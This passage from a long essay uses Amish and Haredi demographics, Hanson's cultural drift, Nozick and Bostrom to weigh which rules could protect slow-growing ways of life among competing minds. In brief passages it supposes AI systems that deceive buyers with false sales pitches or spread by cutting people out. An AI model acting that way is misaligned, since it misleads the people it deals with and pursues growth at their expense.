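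Researchers disagree about the number of Haredim in Israel. Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (2025), published by the Israel Democracy Institute, gives 1.45 million. Regev and Miletzky's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 1.31 million, found by searching government records with an algorithm that uses criteria such as schools and place of residence. Eli Paley, who founded Regev and Miletzky's institute, objects in his foreword to people who portray Haredim as a threat to the state, so he may welcome a lower count. According to The Yeshiva World's *Election Demographics* (2026), the latest figure from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics is 13.9% of the population, which falls between the two estimates.

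| | Amish | Haredim, higher count | Haredim, lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 | 1.45 million | 1.31 million |
| Share of the population | about 0.11% (US and Canada) | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| Earlier share | about 0.09% in 2017 | 10% in 2009 | 2.6% in 1948 |
| Children | 5 or more per family | 6.5 per woman | 6.2 per woman |
| Young people who stay | 85% or more | – | 86.5% |
| Growth per year | 2.5% | 4.2% | 3.45% |

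Other Jewish women in Israel have 2.2 or 2.3 children on average, and the whole Israeli population grew by 1.2% last year, according to Ynet's *Israel's population surpasses 10 million as new Hebrew year begins* (2026).

These figures are good evidence of selection because they cover all of Lewontin's conditions. The communities differ from their neighbours in how they live, the difference affects how many children they have, and most of the children keep to the same way of life. The general argument is weakest on this last condition, because children often disagree with their parents, but here researchers have found that about one in seven leave their parents' way of life. Selection also operates within the Haredi population. Hasidic women average 7 children and Sephardic women 5.3, so the Hasidic share should grow if these rates last and both groups keep the same proportion of their children.

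The Haredim and the Amish are outgrowing the populations around them, but they have little in common with the workaholics Hanson expects to fill an economy of copied minds. About 54% of Haredi men have jobs, compared with 87% of other Jewish men, and many of the Haredi men without jobs study religious texts full time. The Amish do without machines that would raise their output. Both groups give up income for things they value, and they still grow because their growth depends on the number of children they have multiplied by the share who stay.

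### Five generations to parity

Suppose a group has five children per couple and keeps 85% of them. Each generation is then 5 × 0.85 ÷ 2, or about 2.1, times as large as the last. A majority with 1.6 children per couple shrinks to 0.8 of its size. The ratio of group to majority therefore grows about 2.66 times per generation, and a group that starts at 1% of the population draws level after

ln 99 ÷ ln 2.66 ≈ 4.7 generations

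At 30 years per generation, that is about 140 years. In a country of 100 million people, the numbers run as follows.

| Generation | Group (millions) | Majority (millions) | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 79.2 | 3% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 63.4 | 7% |
| 3 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 16% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 40.6 | 33% |
| 5 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 57% |

The table omits people who leave the group. If they join the majority and have as few children as it does, the two populations are nearly equal after five generations, at 43 and 45 million. Because 15% of each generation leaves, the group's share of the total population settles at about 78%, by which time nearly everyone outside the group descends from someone who left.

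### Why such projections fail

Israel has already seen one large gap in birth rates close. In 2002, Arab women there averaged 4.19 children and Jewish women 2.64, according to official figures in World Israel News' *Israeli Jewish births surge in 2026, defying fertility slump across wealthy world* (2026). By the arithmetic above, the Arab share of the population would have risen from about 20% to 28% in one generation. But by 2024 Arab women averaged 2.59 children and Jewish women 3.07, and the Arab share is now about 21%. Part of the Jewish increase comes from the Haredim, who are a growing proportion of Jewish mothers.

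Haredi birth rates are falling too. Cahaner and Malach put them at 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. If the rate kept falling by one child every 18 years, Haredi women would have as few children as other Jewish women by about 2100, though that projection is as naive as the one in the table. Regev and Miletzky attribute the decline to the cost of living, women's entry into more demanding jobs, and more concern for women's health. Haredim are also marrying later. The share of those aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to 36%.

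Growth will continue for decades even so, because 56% of Haredim are under 19. Regev and Miletzky calculate that Haredim will make up 23% of Israelis in 2065 if women continue to have 6.2 children on average, and 18% if the average over the period is 5. The Central Bureau of Statistics had projected 32%. Differing assumptions about how many people are Haredi now, how fast they grow and how many leave can therefore change a forecast more than differing assumptions about future births alone. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports an Israel Democracy Institute forecast in which Haredim reach nearly the same share as in Regev and Miletzky's highest estimate, but in 2050 instead of 2065.

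A group's growth depends as much on how many members leave as on how many are born. If the group in the worked example had three children per couple and kept 70% of them, it would need about 17 generations instead of five to catch up.

Israeli law also supports the Haredi way of life, through military exemptions and state benefits. NEWSru.co.il's *Опубликованы актуальные данные о положении ультраортодоксального сектора* (2026), a Russian-language summary of recent statistics, reports that the number of Haredim exempt from military service as religious students rose from 400 in 1948 to 91,000 in 2023. Households where the father studies full time get about 30% of their income from state benefits. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains why the number of full-time religious students rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. Late in 2025, The Jerusalem Post reported that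 the government was advancing a law on Haredi conscription while the exemptions were under legal scrutiny. If conscription sent more young men out of their communities, or the loss of benefits made large families harder to afford, the Haredi growth rate could change within a few years.

Haredim can influence those laws by voting, however. The two main Haredi parties won 8.2% of the vote in 1992 and 14.1% in 2022. Haredim make up only 10.5% of eligible voters because so many of them are children, so their political weight will keep rising as those children reach voting age, even if births fall. In this case, selection changes the electorate, which influences the laws that affect which group grows.

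The Amish depend less on subsidies but have benefited from a legal exemption. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade. Requiring schools to teach every child enough to earn a living elsewhere would probably lead more people to leave such communities. Only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the exams for Israel's school-leaving certificate, compared with 86% of pupils in the other state schools. Such a requirement looks like a ground rule because it would leave children free to choose any way of life, including their parents'. But a legislator who chose it to shrink the Haredi share of the population would be using it to engineer a particular outcome.

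### What the majority loses

The growing groups keep much of what critics of competition fear losing, and by their own standards their growth creates value. Parenting, which is on Bostrom's list of things worth keeping, is central to Amish and Haredi life but hardly exists in Hanson's economy of ems. Haredim volunteer more than other Israeli Jews (40% against 23%), give to charity more often (89% against 61%), and run interest-free loan funds for members. A third of Haredim are poor, against 14% of other Israeli Jews, but about a quarter of both groups say they are satisfied with their economic situation.

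Someone who cares most about open inquiry, sexual equality or the freedom to choose one's own beliefs would see it differently. So might a young man who leaves a religious school and finds that he lacks the mathematics he needs for a job. No neutral standard can decide between these views, and the descendants may not share their ancestors' values. In Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the writer says that many of his most open-minded friends come from families that recently belonged to insular, high-fertility groups, and that, by some counts, a tenth of Americans descend from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*.

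The majority's share of the population may fall even if its numbers don't. Israel's non-Haredi Jewish population, for example, is growing by about 1.5% a year. In the worked example the majority does shrink, to a third of its original size, but it would shrink slightly faster without the minority, because some people leave the minority and join the majority. Hanson's settlers take stars that slower rivals wanted, whereas an Amish family with seven children doesn't stop its neighbours from having three. The majority and minority compete directly only over things they have to share, such as land and political power.

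### Hanson's cultural drift

Bostrom and Carlsmith fear that competition will become too strong. Hanson accepts that evolution will change his descendants' values, but since 2024 he has argued that selection among human cultures is now too weak. He calls the result cultural drift.

Hanson starts from the idea that people owe their success to copying one another, and that natural selection acts on what they copy. In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he distinguishes habits that one person can change alone from norms that a whole society enforces. A firm can try a new way of keeping accounts, and others will copy it if it works. But nobody can try out a market in human organs, for example, if every country except Iran forbids it. Norms like that improve only when societies with different norms compete and some of them fail.

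Four things determine whether cultural selection works: how many cultures there are, how severely failure is punished, how fast conditions change, and how much cultures change for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson thinks all four were favourable in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Famine, war and disease quickly destroyed those that went wrong, the world economy doubled roughly every thousand years, and each generation tried to live as the last one had. Nation states have since merged these cultures into a few hundred, and international elites increasingly share a single one. Cultures hardly ever die, the economy doubles in less than twenty years, and societies most admire activists who want to change them.

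Having many separate cultures makes it more likely that some sound ones survive. Suppose each culture has an even chance, in any century, of adopting a norm that will eventually ruin it. After a century, about 500 of 1,000 separate cultures would still be sound and could spread into the territory of the rest. If all 1,000 had merged into one, there would be an even chance that no sound culture remained to copy. This assumes that separate cultures fail independently, which is less true the more they imitate one another.

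In Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops*, Hanson names low fertility as the clearest symptom of cultural drift, and suggests that drug addiction, mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine and education may be others. He describes the change as partly random and partly a return to habits that farming societies had suppressed, such as more leisure and less religion. If present trends continue, he expects population and the economy to peak and decline, innovation to stop, and groups like the Amish and Haredim to dominate the world within a few centuries, much as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire. He expects these groups would then become rich, peaceful and uniform, and begin to drift too.

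The dates are roughly right if the growth rates last. If the Amish and Haredim, now about 1.8 million people, doubled in number every 20 years, they would reach eight billion in about 240 years. Hanson and Bostrom agree that modern people have far fewer children than they could. Bostrom expects evolution to close the gap eventually, while Hanson fears what would happen to civilisation in the meantime.

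### Objections to the thesis

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the Amish projection a naive extrapolation that breaks down after a few decades. Hanson replied in the comments that he had called it a "straightforward projection of current trends" to signal that it was naive. He doesn't think it very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario. This is a much weaker claim than many readers take from his posts, because the most likely of a thousand scenarios can still be improbable.

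Another reader argued that these groups can exist only under the protection of richer societies. Hanson answered that both existed long before their neighbours had better technology, though they lived less well. This shows they could survive without modern neighbours, but not that they could grow so fast. Cahaner and Malach list modern medicine and living standards among the reasons for Haredi growth. In 1948 only a few hundred men held the exemptions that tens of thousands hold now.

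Haredi births have fallen while the share of Haredi adults who use the internet has risen from 28% to 69% since 2008. The timing fits his view that the shared world culture is hard to resist, though it doesn't prove that one caused the other. But the fall in births also makes it less likely that these groups will keep their birth rates for the centuries his projection requires.

Others doubt that cultures need to die for norms to change. Another commenter pointed out that slavery disappeared from most of the world because people changed their minds, and few of them had to die for it. This is a serious objection, since it means that imitation can change even deep norms much faster than births can. Hanson could reply that people imitate what has prestige, and that prestige has drifted away from what helps a society last, but this is hard to test without first agreeing on which norms are harmful.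 He sees the clearest evidence in births, where the effect on population is obvious. The case is much weaker for the other symptoms on his list, such as spending on education.

Some readers think that cultural variety is already returning as people sort themselves into separate online communities. Hanson accepts this but replies that members of those communities still live under the same laws. By his reasoning, the exemptions for the Amish and Haredim are unusually important because they let these groups differ in schooling and military service, where most citizens have no choice.

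Innovation is the weakest part of Hanson's forecast of decline. He relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but *Nothing Human* notes that the economist Charles Jones, who wrote one of the main papers, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd said that ten billion is a lot of people, and that he would worry more about 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The models do support slower innovation in a shrinking population, but the population would have to shrink for a long time before innovation nearly stopped, and machines that do research could prevent that.

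*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, raises the more basic question of why drift is a problem at all. The post argues that if the Amish replace a culture that has stopped having children, selection is working as it should. Everything Hanson would regret losing, such as liberalism and innovation, is something his own culture values. Hanson agreed in the comments. He wants people to look at their culture from outside so that they notice the threat to what they love about it, much as admirers of Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He also argues that the collapse of a global culture would do widespread damage.

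This answer is coherent, but it limits what Hanson can recommend. If the aim is to keep liberalism and free inquiry, a remedy that restores adaptation by discarding them fails. Nothing Human suggests his reasoning may be circular, since he wants to protect some values from selection but also blames such protection for the drift.

### Competition among AIs as a remedy

Hanson rejects the obvious ways to strengthen selection. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would work but do terrible harm, and splitting the world into insular communities would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (Overcoming Bias), he is more hopeful about competition among AI systems. Most people don't want markets to control more of human life, but they seem willing to let markets control AI. If AI systems become broadly as capable as people before civilisation declines,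 competition among them could be strong enough to end the drift. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AI so much that they protect it from the market, or by fearing it so much that they force it to follow human culture.

Readers raised the strongest objection to Hanson's plan, which is that he doesn't say for whom the new cultures would be adaptive. An AI culture that earns profits and spreads might do best by cutting people out. One comment on the Overcoming Bias post, written with the help of AI, compared selection to a river that cuts a canyon without aiming at any shape. Competition among AI systems would restore adaptation in the sense that something would keep growing, but it wouldn't restore the birth rates, freedoms or habits of inquiry that Hanson wants to save. The token market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment was also highly selective, and it eliminated correct answers.

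In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that people steer culture deliberately. They would have to learn how to manage it, perhaps by studying corporate cultures first, and build governments that reliably achieve the goals they are given. They would also have to value adaptation more, which he considers the hardest part. For example, markets could estimate how well a small group will do in the long run, and the group's governors could be rewarded when the estimate rises and lose their jobs when it falls. Because few people care about their group's adaptive success, he would accept substitutes such as the date by which a million people live in space.

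These goals are designed. A government that paid its officials to raise such an estimate would come close to pursuing growth for its own sake, which is the trait that makes power-maximising agents dangerous. Its citizens could still want other things, though.

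## Rules that protect only property and contract

Unlike Hanson's plan to reward officials when an estimate of their group's success rises, the minimal proposal sets no goal for government. It is the permissive framework that most of the cases so far have assumed. Some of its defenders think protecting property and contract would be enough to keep worthwhile lives safe, even against much stronger competitors.

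### Law before values

Hanson defended this view in a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the big picture. He argued that someone who has to move to another country looks for a place where she can earn a living, buy good things cheaply and feel safe from theft and violence, and pays little attention to how its people answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way. If robots get what they want by trading for it, it doesn't much matter what they want, so the important thing is that they keep the law.

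He allows some exceptions. People might dislike robots that crowd their favourite hiking trails, and might welcome robots that share their tastes in food, because the extra demand would bring more choice to local shops. If robots could vote, their values would matter more, because they might repeal the law that protects everyone else. If they were very unhappy, they might revolt.

Hanson compares humanity in a world of vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have no skills to sell, so they care mainly about prices and safety. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, human savings should buy a comfortable place in the robots' world, though not a central one.

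The argument depends mostly on that condition. If robots rely on the courts for their own disputes, a robot that seizes human land makes every other robot's property less secure. But if, as Millidge suggests, AI systems could read one another's minds well enough to prevent cheating, they would have little need for courts, and human property would depend on laws that nobody powerful needed.

In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blogger replying to Hanson thought that shared values would be far better in principle. Trading with the world economy is good, but an economy that wanted above all to please you would be better still. However, values are hard to check. People can't predict how a more intelligent agent will pursue its aims, so they can't easily infer those aims from its behaviour. They can more easily tell whether it has broken a simple rule. An inspector can find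 out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its break policy is the best one by some agreed set of values. The blogger made an exception for an AI system that became so powerful so quickly that only its programmer had any say. Its values would then matter most, because nobody else could enforce a rule.

One reader of Hanson's post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Hanson's rules would allow this if the robots bought the material first. The same reader objected that small advantages had let elites oppress everyone else for 6,000 years, and that fair markets appeared only when something stopped the elites from cheating. On this view, a law that protects property must also keep power from concentrating, which is a bigger task than Hanson describes.

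### A framework for many communities

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a similar legal order in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and he thought it could be inspiring as well as just. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that he believed people differ too much for any one kind of society to suit them all. He listed dozens of people, including Socrates, Buddha, Picasso and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He concluded that the state should protect everybody's rights and let anyone start a community on any plan, as long as nobody is forced to join or stay. One community might hold all property in common, and another might put worship at the centre of public life. The Fraser Institute guide gives the example of the Amish, who live without electricity. Outsiders may think electricity improves life, but they have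 no grounds for stopping the Amish from living without it.

By this argument, competition doesn't endanger slow growers inside such communities. The spenders in the earlier example get richer every year, and if nobody can take their wealth, they can keep holding concerts while the reinvestors come to own nearly everything else.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the spenders want. Nozick distinguished existential utopians, who want their kind of community to exist somewhere, from missionary utopians, who want to persuade everyone to join it. A falling share needn't trouble existential utopians, but it would disappoint missionary ones, as well as Bostrom, who wants eudaemonic agents to control as much of the universe as possible.

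Nozick expected the framework to improve communities over time, as people tried them out, left the ones they disliked and copied the ones that worked. He called this a filter. It selects communities by where people choose to live, but communities also grow through births, and the ones that grow fastest may not be the ones people prefer. A community that keeps 95% of its children and has 1.6 per couple shrinks by about a quarter each generation, while one that keeps 70% and has five per couple grows by three-quarters. The second eventually outnumbers the first, even though a smaller share of its children choose to stay. Among minds that can copy themselves, growth from within could easily outweigh movement between communities.

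The framework may not be neutral either. Mark Friedman, who defends Nozick in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, reports several objections by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Even a minimal state has to raise taxes, which might make it hard for communities that produce little surplus to survive. It also has to decide how easy leaving a community should be. Kukathas concludes that a state is never merely a framework, because it offers a way of life of its own and can defend it by force. Friedman replies that Nozick was describing an ideal state, and that the record of real states doesn't count against the ideal.

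According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's state doesn't levy taxes. It sells protection as a business would, and gives free or subsidised protection to some of the people it stops from protecting themselves. This meets the objection about taxes, but a poor community may still struggle with the fees. Suppose protection costs the spenders 1% of their income at first, and its price keeps pace with the wealth of their strongest neighbours. If the price rises by 5% a year and the spenders' income by 4%, protection would take all their income after about 460 years.

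### Bostrom's three objections

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that secure property is enough to protect eudaemonic lives. He first sets out the case for leaving things to the market. Governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves now, and people who value music or friendship spend their own money and time on them, so perhaps eudaemonic lives need no further help.

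Property may not stay secure under these rules. Agents without eudaemonic values might rob the others in a single coup or a series of small assaults, or legally, by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose on balance because they are less productive. Hanson made a similar exception for robots that vote, so both men think the protection is weak against the legal route. A group can gain political influence just by growing, as the Haredim have in Israel.

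Eudaemonic agents might survive even if enforcement broke down. Bostrom expects a war over resources to involve shifting alliances, with both types of agent on every side. If agents could prove that they had joined an alliance permanently, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, alliances would compete for uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents might then get good terms from the side that won, and be safe from then on. But this would be a wasteful way to reach security, and it wouldn't help those who had joined the losers.

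His second objection is that the law can pass an estate to the heirs but can't make them share their parents' values. For the eudaemonic type to last, its members must either live indefinitely without changing their values or produce successors who share those values almost exactly. Otherwise, enough agents of the other type must convert to replace the losses. Suppose both types grow at the same rate, and in each generation 2% of eudaemonic agents convert to the other type while 1% of the others convert back. The eudaemonic share then settles at a third, whatever its initial size. If nobody converts back, it falls toward zero.

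Contracts might slow the loss of human values. Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which an agent that is about to modify itself gives someone it trusts the power to reverse the change if the agent wouldn't have approved of the result beforehand. An emulation could give this power to an unmodified copy of itself. Nozick's framework seems to allow such pacts, since he thought people could bind themselves permanently. But the copy might not be intelligent enough to judge the modified version.

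A pact also can't bind children, who never signed it. Nozick wanted the framework to ensure that children learn about other ways of life and to protect everyone's right to leave their community. Both rules make it harder for a community to pass on its values intact. He also suggested that members could agree in advance on compensation if their community later changed its character, but compensation wouldn't preserve their way of life.

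The last objection would hold even if property were safe and values passed on perfectly. Many people may want eudaemonic lives to exist in the distant future, even if they won't be there themselves. The survival of such lives is a public good, because everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give $1,000 to guarantee it, and a fund could do so for $100 million, or $100 each. If one person's $100 raises the chance of success by a millionth, it is worth only a tenth of a cent to that person. So each of them spends the money on something else, and the fund gets nothing.

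People can write contracts for this too, such as a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. This can work in a small group, but in a group of a million, anyone who expects the others to reach the target saves $100 by not signing. Communities such as the Haredim, with their volunteers and loan funds, often do better than this calculation suggests, but their members can see who contributes and benefit from what their neighbours give. Nobody can see what strangers ten thousand years from now will contribute, or benefit from it. The objection is therefore strong for the far future, which Bostrom cares about most, and much weaker for a way of life that people enjoy today.

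### Claims on what nobody owns

Bostrom also worries about the resources of space, which no one owns yet. This raises the question of how anyone first comes to own something.

The philosopher John Locke thought that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick found the idea about work puzzling, and asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

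Locke's proviso about leaving enough for others looks more useful to slow settlers, but Nozick saw a problem with reading it strictly. Whoever takes the last free plot leaves nothing for the next person, so his claim is void. The person before him then took the last plot that anyone could legitimately claim, so her claim is void too, and the same reasoning voids every earlier claim. Nozick therefore preferred a weaker condition, under which claiming a thing is wrong if others end up worse off because they can no longer use what they used to use freely, but losing the chance to claim it themselves doesn't count. This rule forbids taking the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever one likes for the water, but it would let Hanson's settlers take every star in the galaxy, because nobody else was using them.

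Nozick's rule therefore lets the fastest settlers take everything, and anyone who wants a different result has to allocate claims before the race begins. Suppose a treaty gave the eight billion people alive today equal claims on the 4.1 billion galaxies that probes could reach at 99% of light speed, or about half a galaxy each. Nobody would gain territory by hurrying, and people with no interest in settling space would own as much as anyone else. They could lease their claims to settlers for a share of what the settlers produced.

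The treaty would depend on distant settlers respecting these claims, and it would also need a rule for idle property. If owners had to use a galaxy to keep it, the race would start again, but without that requirement an owner could leave a galaxy empty forever.

Owners who wanted money now could also sell their claims to more patient buyers, and after enough sales the galaxies might belong to much the same people who would have won the race. The result would still be better than a race, because the sellers would have been paid and nobody would have wasted resources trying to arrive first. Allocating claims in advance can prevent that waste, but ownership can still become concentrated as long as people are free to sell.

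The date of the treaty also matters. If emulations already existed and each counted as a person, whoever had made the most copies would get the most galaxies.

### A dividend that names no way of life

A state could add another neutral ground rule to the framework by taxing all wealth at the same rate and sharing the proceeds equally. The tax would have to be compulsory, because people who expected to pay in more than they got back would stay out of a voluntary scheme. Nozick would have rejected it, because he thought a kibbutz may share its own wealth among its members but a nation may not compel one community to support another.

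Take the reinvestors and spenders again, whose wealth grows at 5% and 4% a year, and suppose the two groups contain equal numbers of people. The state taxes all wealth at 2% a year and pays everybody the same dividend, so each group receives half of the proceeds. Let *s* be the spenders' share of all wealth. Each year,

- slower growth reduces the share by 0.01 × *s* × (1 − *s*)
- the tax and the dividend together change it by 0.02 × (½ − *s*)

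The share stops moving when these cancel out:

0.01 × *s* × (1 − *s*) = 0.02 × (½ − *s*)

This simplifies to *s*² − 3*s* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5) ÷ 2, or about 0.38. At this tax rate, the spenders' share therefore settles at about 38% instead of falling towards zero, even though the law treats spending and reinvesting the same.

| Tax on wealth | Spenders' eventual share | Eventual growth of total wealth |
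|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 29% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 38% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 45% | 4.5% |

Growth is slower with the tax because the spenders still have wealth to enjoy. At a tax of 2%, the economy eventually grows about 0.4 points more slowly, which equals the share of total wealth the spenders use for enjoyment each year. The tax doesn't waste anything, but a neighbouring country without it would eventually double in size relative to this one about every 180 years.

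The 38% figure also depends on the spenders saving their dividends. If they spend a fifth of their dividends, as they do with their other returns, their share settles at about 32%. If they spend all their dividends, their share of wealth still falls to zero, but they keep an income worth 1% of all wealth each year.

The rule also takes a long time to help spenders who start out rich. If they begin with 99% of the wealth, as in the original example, they pay nearly all the tax and get back only half of it. The reinvestors then catch up in about 85 years instead of 460. It takes about five centuries for the spenders' share to become larger than it would have been without the rule.

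Researchers have studied the same rule in a model where wealth grows at the same average rate for everyone and people differ only in luck. In *Far from equilibrium* (2016), a study of wealth in the United States, each person pays in proportion to wealth and receives an equal share of the total. According to *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021), inequality in this model rises forever without such payments but stabilizes with them. *A Fokker-Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) gives a formula for the stable distribution, and simulations match the formula.

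Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth, and each person's wealth fluctuates by about 20% a year. With a 2% tax, the formula implies that the person in the middle ends up with about 60% of average wealth. Without the tax, that person would have about 14% of the average after one century and less than 0.01% after five centuries. Wealth can therefore become extremely concentrated even if no one is thriftier than anyone else, so a group's falling share doesn't prove that its values are a handicap.

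The model can't show what the tax costs, however, because in this version the economy grows at the same rate whatever the tax, as *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) points out. The case of the reinvestors and spenders shows one cost, because the two groups differ in how much they save. Another would arise if reinvestors responded to the tax by saving less.

### When people can be copied

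Equal payments give each group half the proceeds only while the two groups are the same size. Spenders' share of wealth settles at about 18% if they make up a quarter of the population, and at about 0.7% if they make up a hundredth. Human populations change slowly enough for a legislature to respond, but Shulman and Bostrom write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that quick and exact reproduction is one of the most basic features of software.

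Suppose the reinvestors copy themselves so fast that they soon make up almost the whole population. The spenders still pay 2% a year but get practically nothing back, so their wealth grows at 2% while the reinvestors' grows at slightly more than 5%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the spenders have about 3% of the total after a century. Without the tax and the dividend, which were supposed to protect them, they would have had 27%.

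The example ignores the cost of running the copies, which limits how many are worth making. Suppose a thousand people share a fund of $20 million a year, so each receives $20,000, and a mind costs $1 an hour to run, or $8,760 a year. Making a copy just to collect its dividend is profitable until about 2,280 minds share the fund and each receives only $8,760. A human who needs $15,000 a year for food and housing can then no longer live on the dividend.

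Bostrom argues that a state that guaranteed a minimum income to every emulation and allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, even with stellar economic growth. He notes that even settling space in all directions at the speed of light wouldn't prevent this. Between its tenth and twentieth years, a region that expanded at a constant speed would grow eightfold in volume, while a population that doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold. A dividend can't bankrupt the state in this way because it pays out only what the tax brings in, but the payments shrink instead.

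The rule therefore has to limit copying or decide who counts as a person. Requiring people to endow every copy they make would limit copying, but the requirement would have to apply everywhere. Otherwise, people would make copies abroad and bring them home to collect benefits.

Lawmakers could also give each lineage one claim, so that copies would divide their original's dividend as heirs divide an estate. Nobody would then gain by copying, so lawmakers would not need to forbid it. Votes could be divided the same way, which would stop the fastest copiers from outvoting everyone else and repealing the rule.

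If children, like copies, had to divide their parents' claims, members of large families would end up with smaller claims. After five generations, someone whose ancestors all had five children per couple would hold about a hundredth of a claim, while someone whose ancestors all had 1.6 would hold about three claims. The rule would greatly disadvantage the Amish, who have large families, even though it doesn't mention any way of life.

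If newborn children received full claims and copies received none, the law would treat having a child, but not copying, as making a new person. This is reasonable when a copy has just been made, because it starts with the same memories and aims as its original, but it becomes less reasonable as the copy lives its own life. People would also look for ways around the distinction. Two emulations might blend their minds and call the result their child, or someone might edit a copy until it no longer resembled the original.

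People would also have to be unable to sell their claims. Otherwise, spenders could sell all their future dividends to patient buyers and end up roughly where they would have been without the rule. A lasting dividend therefore requires a limit on freedom of contract. Nozick would have found this limit hard to accept, since he thought a free system would even allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

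### Harms that ground rules can remove

In cases of theft, fraud and wasteful races, someone affected objects at the time or soon afterwards, or would gladly have signed an agreement to prevent the harm. Owners object to thieves, and buyers object when they discover that a trained model's sales pitch was false. Settlers who have a use for the stars would all rather not burn them in a race. Ground rules can deal with such harms wherever they can be enforced through courts, inspectors or treaties.

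Other harms come from choices that everyone involved accepts. The table sorts the main ones by what ground rules could do about them.

| Harm | What a ground rule could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and confiscation | Punish them, if powerful agents also need the courts | Laws that powerful agents obtain in their own favour |
| Deceptive selling | Ban fraud and require warranties | Persuasion that contains no false claim |
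| Races for unclaimed goods | Allocate claims in advance | Concentration through sales, and claims too distant to enforce |
| Wages that copying drives down | Pay a dividend, or make people endow their copies | A wage no higher than the cost of running a mind |
| A falling share for slow growers | Pay a dividend | Disputes over who may collect it |
| Values that change between generations | Enforce pacts between adults | Children who want something else |
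| Too little money for distant future lives | Enforce conditional pledges | People who leave the paying to others |

Whether a sale breaks these rules can depend on what the buyer knew. An emulation that hands its decisions to an executive module has agreed to every step, so there is no victim to complain. But if the seller knew that its customers would stop being conscious and hid this from them, the sale would be fraud. A duty to disclose would help buyers who want to stay conscious, but it would not stop those who understand the risk and buy the module anyway because they can't earn a living without it.

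Nozick and Bostrom would disagree about whether the harms in the last column call for any further rule. Nozick thought that the justice of people's holdings depends on how they got them, so if every step was fair, nobody has a complaint about the result, even if the spenders end up with almost nothing. Bostrom is concerned with the outcome. He says a plague that killed every mammal would be a disaster even though the germs would have proved fitter, and his worry about eudaemonic agents would remain even if no one had ever wronged them.

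## Taxes, bans and a single authority

People who share Bostrom's worry want rules that do more than protect property and contract. Bostrom sees only two possibilities. A society can prevent agents that would crowd out eudaemonic ones from arising, or it can change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do best in at least part of the economy.

### Keeping dangerous types out

Copying errors are easy to prevent in software, and engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. But new types can also arise without them. Someone might combine modules from several minds and get a character nobody predicted, or install a mental ability that changes how the old ones work. An ordinary child can grow up to be a ruthless maximiser, and an adult can become one after meeting a persuasive idea. Bostrom thinks a society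 that wanted to prevent all this might have to ban personal experiments and enhancement and forbid any social reorganisation. He considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would copy themselves without limit and give up all leisure if it got them ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

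Making them rarer would help little. In the earlier example, reinvestors' wealth grows at 5% a year and spenders' at 4%. Reinvestors who start with 1% of all wealth catch up in about 460 years, and those who start with a millionth catch up in about 1,380. Cutting their starting share by a factor of 10,000 only triples the delay, because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' starting wealth. In the economy where assets return 100% a year, the same cut lengthens the delay from 23 years to 69.

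Bostrom therefore says prevention cannot work as a complete solution. He would still use it where its drawbacks are small, it is ethically acceptable and it averts a clear harm. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values. Carlsmith's proposed ban on power-maximising agents is a similar measure.

### Taxing what wins

The simplest way to change the fitness function would be to ban minds from outsourcing their faculties. Bostrom thinks this would make many tasks less efficient, since his scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do them. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their faculties, so that minds would outsource only where they gain most.

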